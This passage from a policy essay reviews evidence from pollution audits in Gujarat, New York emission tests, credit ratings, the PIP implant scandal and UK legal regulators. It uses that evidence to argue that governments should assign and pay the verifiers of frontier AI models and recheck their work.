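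Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest difference compared with the variation among plants. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants among those that hired their own auditors. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

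The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when they found one above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if an auditor reported its pollution honestly.

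### Which change made the auditors honest?

Duflo and colleagues can't say for certain what effect each change had, because every plant in the treated group got all the changes. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

The researchers do have some evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the treated plants fell during the first year, as the plants cleaned up, and then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But they introduced the bonus everywhere at once, so this comparison isn't experimental and assumes that nothing else changed at the treated plants at the turn of the year.

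There is weaker evidence that rechecks helped too. Late in the experiment, the engineers also began repeating measurements at plants that hired their own auditors. Audit firms that had recently been rechecked then reported more accurately at those plants, presumably because they realised their work there might be rechecked as well.

The data don't show the separate effects of random assignment and the common fund, the two changes that bear most directly on who should choose and pay an inspector, so Duflo and colleagues rely on reasoning. They argue that if fees rose without rechecks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If rechecks were added but plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would fail if the fee were too low to cover the samples. This reasoning is plausible, and it fits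 the game by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, in which regulators that companies can't choose still become lax when strictness isn't rewarded. But a government that adopted only one of the four changes wouldn't know whether it would work.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the auditors and engineers might eventually have started to collude. Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the new arrangement cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from less pollution, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

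### Car tests and the garage next door

The Gujarat experiment removed the auditors' need to compete for clients, whereas a regulatory market relies on competition. Evidence of how competition affects inspectors comes from New York State, which licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars.

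In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. About 700 of every 10,000 cars fail, and one more rival nearby turns about nine of those failures into passes. The first rival seems to matter about three times as much as the average one.

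The garages had a financial reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth far more than a $27 test.

Places with many garages might have cleaner cars, so the researchers looked for patterns that only competition would explain. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a city government or a university, and these didn't become more lenient when more garages were nearby. New garages, which need customers most, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Nearby rivals made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. Bennett and colleagues still caution that they have not definitively proved cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

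They also found that some mechanics probably cheated by erasing a car's stored fault codes before the test. Erasing the codes resets several of the car's self-checks, which then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars built up to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made erased codes much harder to hide on those. Extra rivals raised the pass rate of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition did harm where the test left room for leniency, and the stricter test removed most of that room. Nobody has yet designed a test of weapons risk that leaves a verifier as little discretion.

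### Rating agencies before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the early 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) mentions the explanation that cheap photocopying had let investors share ratings without buying them. Similarly, if some customers paid for independent checks of AI models, others could use the results without paying once they were public.

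Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch grew faster. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher (from A− to A, say) for about one firm in five, or one in nine after adjusting for differences between firms.

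The ratings also became less informative. Firms with a poor rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a good one where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, so the agencies had less reason to protect it.

However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries, so the evidence on ordinary corporate bonds is mixed. Firms also have little scope to shop around in this market, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays.

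Mortgage securities were different because the banks that created these bundles of home loans could keep an agency from rating them by withholding the information it needed, so an agency that was too strict could lose the business. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Banks and funds had treated the securities as nearly riskless because of these ratings. S&P later paid $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had inflated its ratings.

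The 2008 crisis is strong evidence against letting the rated firm pay for its ratings, but weaker evidence about the effects of competition among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn say their results on competition have limited bearing on the crisis because Fitch was already a major rater of mortgage securities.

Since then, less established agencies have gained ground in a newer part of the market, private ratings, which only the issuer and a few investors see. Institutional Investor reports that the three large agencies privately rated about 1,000 securities in both 2019 and 2023, while smaller specialised agencies went from about 2,000 to about 7,000. Bloomberg Law's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) describes a Columbia Business School study that found private ratings systematically understate risk. Private Equity Wire reported that KBRA, an agency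 with an interest in the matter, objected that the strongest evidence came from riskier securities, which are a small part of the market.

The buyers of these securities don't necessarily want strict ratings either. Many are insurance companies, which need less capital when the rating is higher. AI certificates could have a similar problem if the law rewarded customers for using certified systems, because neither the developer nor the customer would then gain from strict verification.

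### The breast implants that nobody tested

In the European Union, private certifiers authorised by national governments approve most higher-risk medical devices. A manufacturer can hire any of them, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. This is close to the cross-border market that Hadfield and Clark propose, except that the certifiers apply the EU's own rules.

TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined the business records, which might have shown what PIP was buying, or had an implant tested. PIP's founder admitted to police that he had told staff to deceive the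 certifier.

French health inspectors found the unapproved silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants. The founder went to prison for fraud. Courts disagreed about the responsibility of the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The EU's top court held in 2017 that the law had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records unless there were signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

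PIP doesn't seem to have moved to TÜV Rheinland in search of leniency, and didn't need it, because the certifier followed a procedure that a dishonest client could easily defeat. Other certifiers may have been laxer. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same faults as one that its maker had withdrawn, and found a certifier in Slovakia that was willing to approve it.

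### Lawyers who can choose their regulator

Several approved regulators of lawyers have coexisted in England and Wales since the Legal Services Act 2007, and some firms can choose between them. A firm that handles house sales can work under the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) or the much smaller Council for Licensed Conveyancers. Accountancy firms that want to handle dead people's estates can work under the accountants' own institute.

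Firms have not rushed to the laxest regulator. The SRA still oversees around 9,000 law firms and the conveyancers' council a little over 200. Some firms have switched, but it is hard to say whether they wanted leniency or a regulator that specialised in their work. One reason so few switched is that a firm leaving the SRA could have to buy years of extra insurance against old claims, a barrier the SRA itself proposed to remove. Another is that solicitors value their professional title, which clients recognise.

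The Legal Services Board, the public body that oversees the regulators, has sometimes stopped them from lowering standards. In 2014 it refused to let the SRA cut the minimum insurance that solicitors must hold from £2 million to £500,000. It has been less successful at noticing failures in time. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. A review for the Board found that the SRA had not acted adequately, and the Board began enforcement action against the SRA. But it could hardly close the SRA, because no other regulator could take on 9,000 firms.

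### Would stricter supervision have helped?

Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that the garages, rating agencies and certifiers misbehaved because no government properly measured results and withdrew the licences of those that failed, as Hadfield and Clark propose.

| Case | Did firms move to a laxer inspector? | Did the state measure results? | Did it withdraw licences? |
|---|---|---|---|
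| **Gujarat, normal system** | Probably, since audits cost less than honest testing | No, it barely used the reports | It could, but this deterred few auditors |
| **New York garages** | Some drivers did | No, it audited the garages' conduct | Yes, 66 in 2010 |
| **Credit ratings** | Disputed for corporate bonds; likely for mortgage securities | Defaults appeared years later | No large agency lost its approval |
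| **PIP** | No sign of it | Not until 2010 | TÜV Rheinland kept its approval |
| **Lawyers** | Few firms moved | Partly | Not from the SRA |

New York is the hardest case for this reply. In 2010 the state audited garages nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover, and visited every garage at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 more. Competition was still associated with higher pass rates. An advocate could answer that New York was checking whether garages followed the procedure, not how much the cars emitted. Roadside sensors can measure emissions directly, and studies using them have found that the worst 5 per cent of cars produce half of the total.

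Evidence on ratings of governments' debt fits the advocates' reply better. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings from 2000 to 2016, found signs that one smaller agency was lenient when it entered the market, and that greater pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

The Gujarat experiment also partly supports the reply. The regulator had long been able to punish dishonest auditors, but it had no independent measurements to compare with their reports. Once the engineers supplied some, most of the false reporting stopped. But the experiment also took away the plants' choice of auditor, so nobody knows how much the rechecks would have achieved if plants could still choose.

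Governments can remove weak inspectors by tightening the rules, but they must then cope with a shortage, as the EU did after the PIP scandal. The EU required certifiers to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, and made every certifier apply again under tougher rules. About 80 certifiers had worked under the old system, but fewer than 40 had approval under the new one at the start of 2023. Manufacturers faced long queues, and the EU postponed its deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028.

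The Gujarat engineers checked the auditors by repeating their measurements, without counting illnesses caused by pollution. A government could check an AI verifier the same way, by having a second team repeat some of its tests on the same version of the model. This would let it compare verifiers, which it can't do by counting catastrophes.

### Who should choose and pay an AI verifier?

The evidence favours having the government assign verifiers to developers and pay them a fixed fee from a fund that all developers pay into. The fee should cover thorough testing, since an auditor who can't afford to take the samples may invent the results. The FRONTIER Act would need changes to work this way, though it lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, which could serve as rechecks.

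Rechecking one assessment in five, as in Gujarat, would be too little. Suppose twelve developers each have two assessments a year. A verifier with two clients does four assessments, and at that rate it has a 41 per cent chance that none of them is rechecked that year. With only 24 assessments in total, the government could recheck part of every one.

The comparison with pollution is weakest in the repeatability of the tests. Competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, which can be compared with a legal limit, but one competent team attacking an AI model may think of a trick that another misses. A bonus for matching the recheck would therefore encourage verifiers to run the same standard tests, when the most valuable verifier may be the one that tries something new. Rechecks would still help catch gross negligence, such as missing a simple attack or reporting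 tests that were never run.

Random assignment is also harder with few verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and measuring smoke is a fairly standard skill. An AI verifier that knows a lot about biology may know little about cyberattacks, so the government would have to match verifiers' skills to the models. A verifier would also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, although a long relationship gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

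A developer can also tempt a tester with a job. A textile mill in Surat probably had few jobs that would tempt its auditor, while a frontier developer can offer a tester a very large salary. Having the government assign verifiers wouldn't remove that temptation, so it would also need to impose a waiting period before testers could join a company they had assessed. PIP adds the problem of deliberate deception. A verifier that announces its visits and sees only what the developer shows it can be wrong even if it is honest and well paid, so it needs access to internal records and the right to arrive without notice.

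Honest reports also change little unless somebody acts on them. The Gujarat regulator cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment, so the dirtiest had reason to worry about what an auditor wrote. By contrast, the EU's AI Office had not announced an order against any model by early December 2026.
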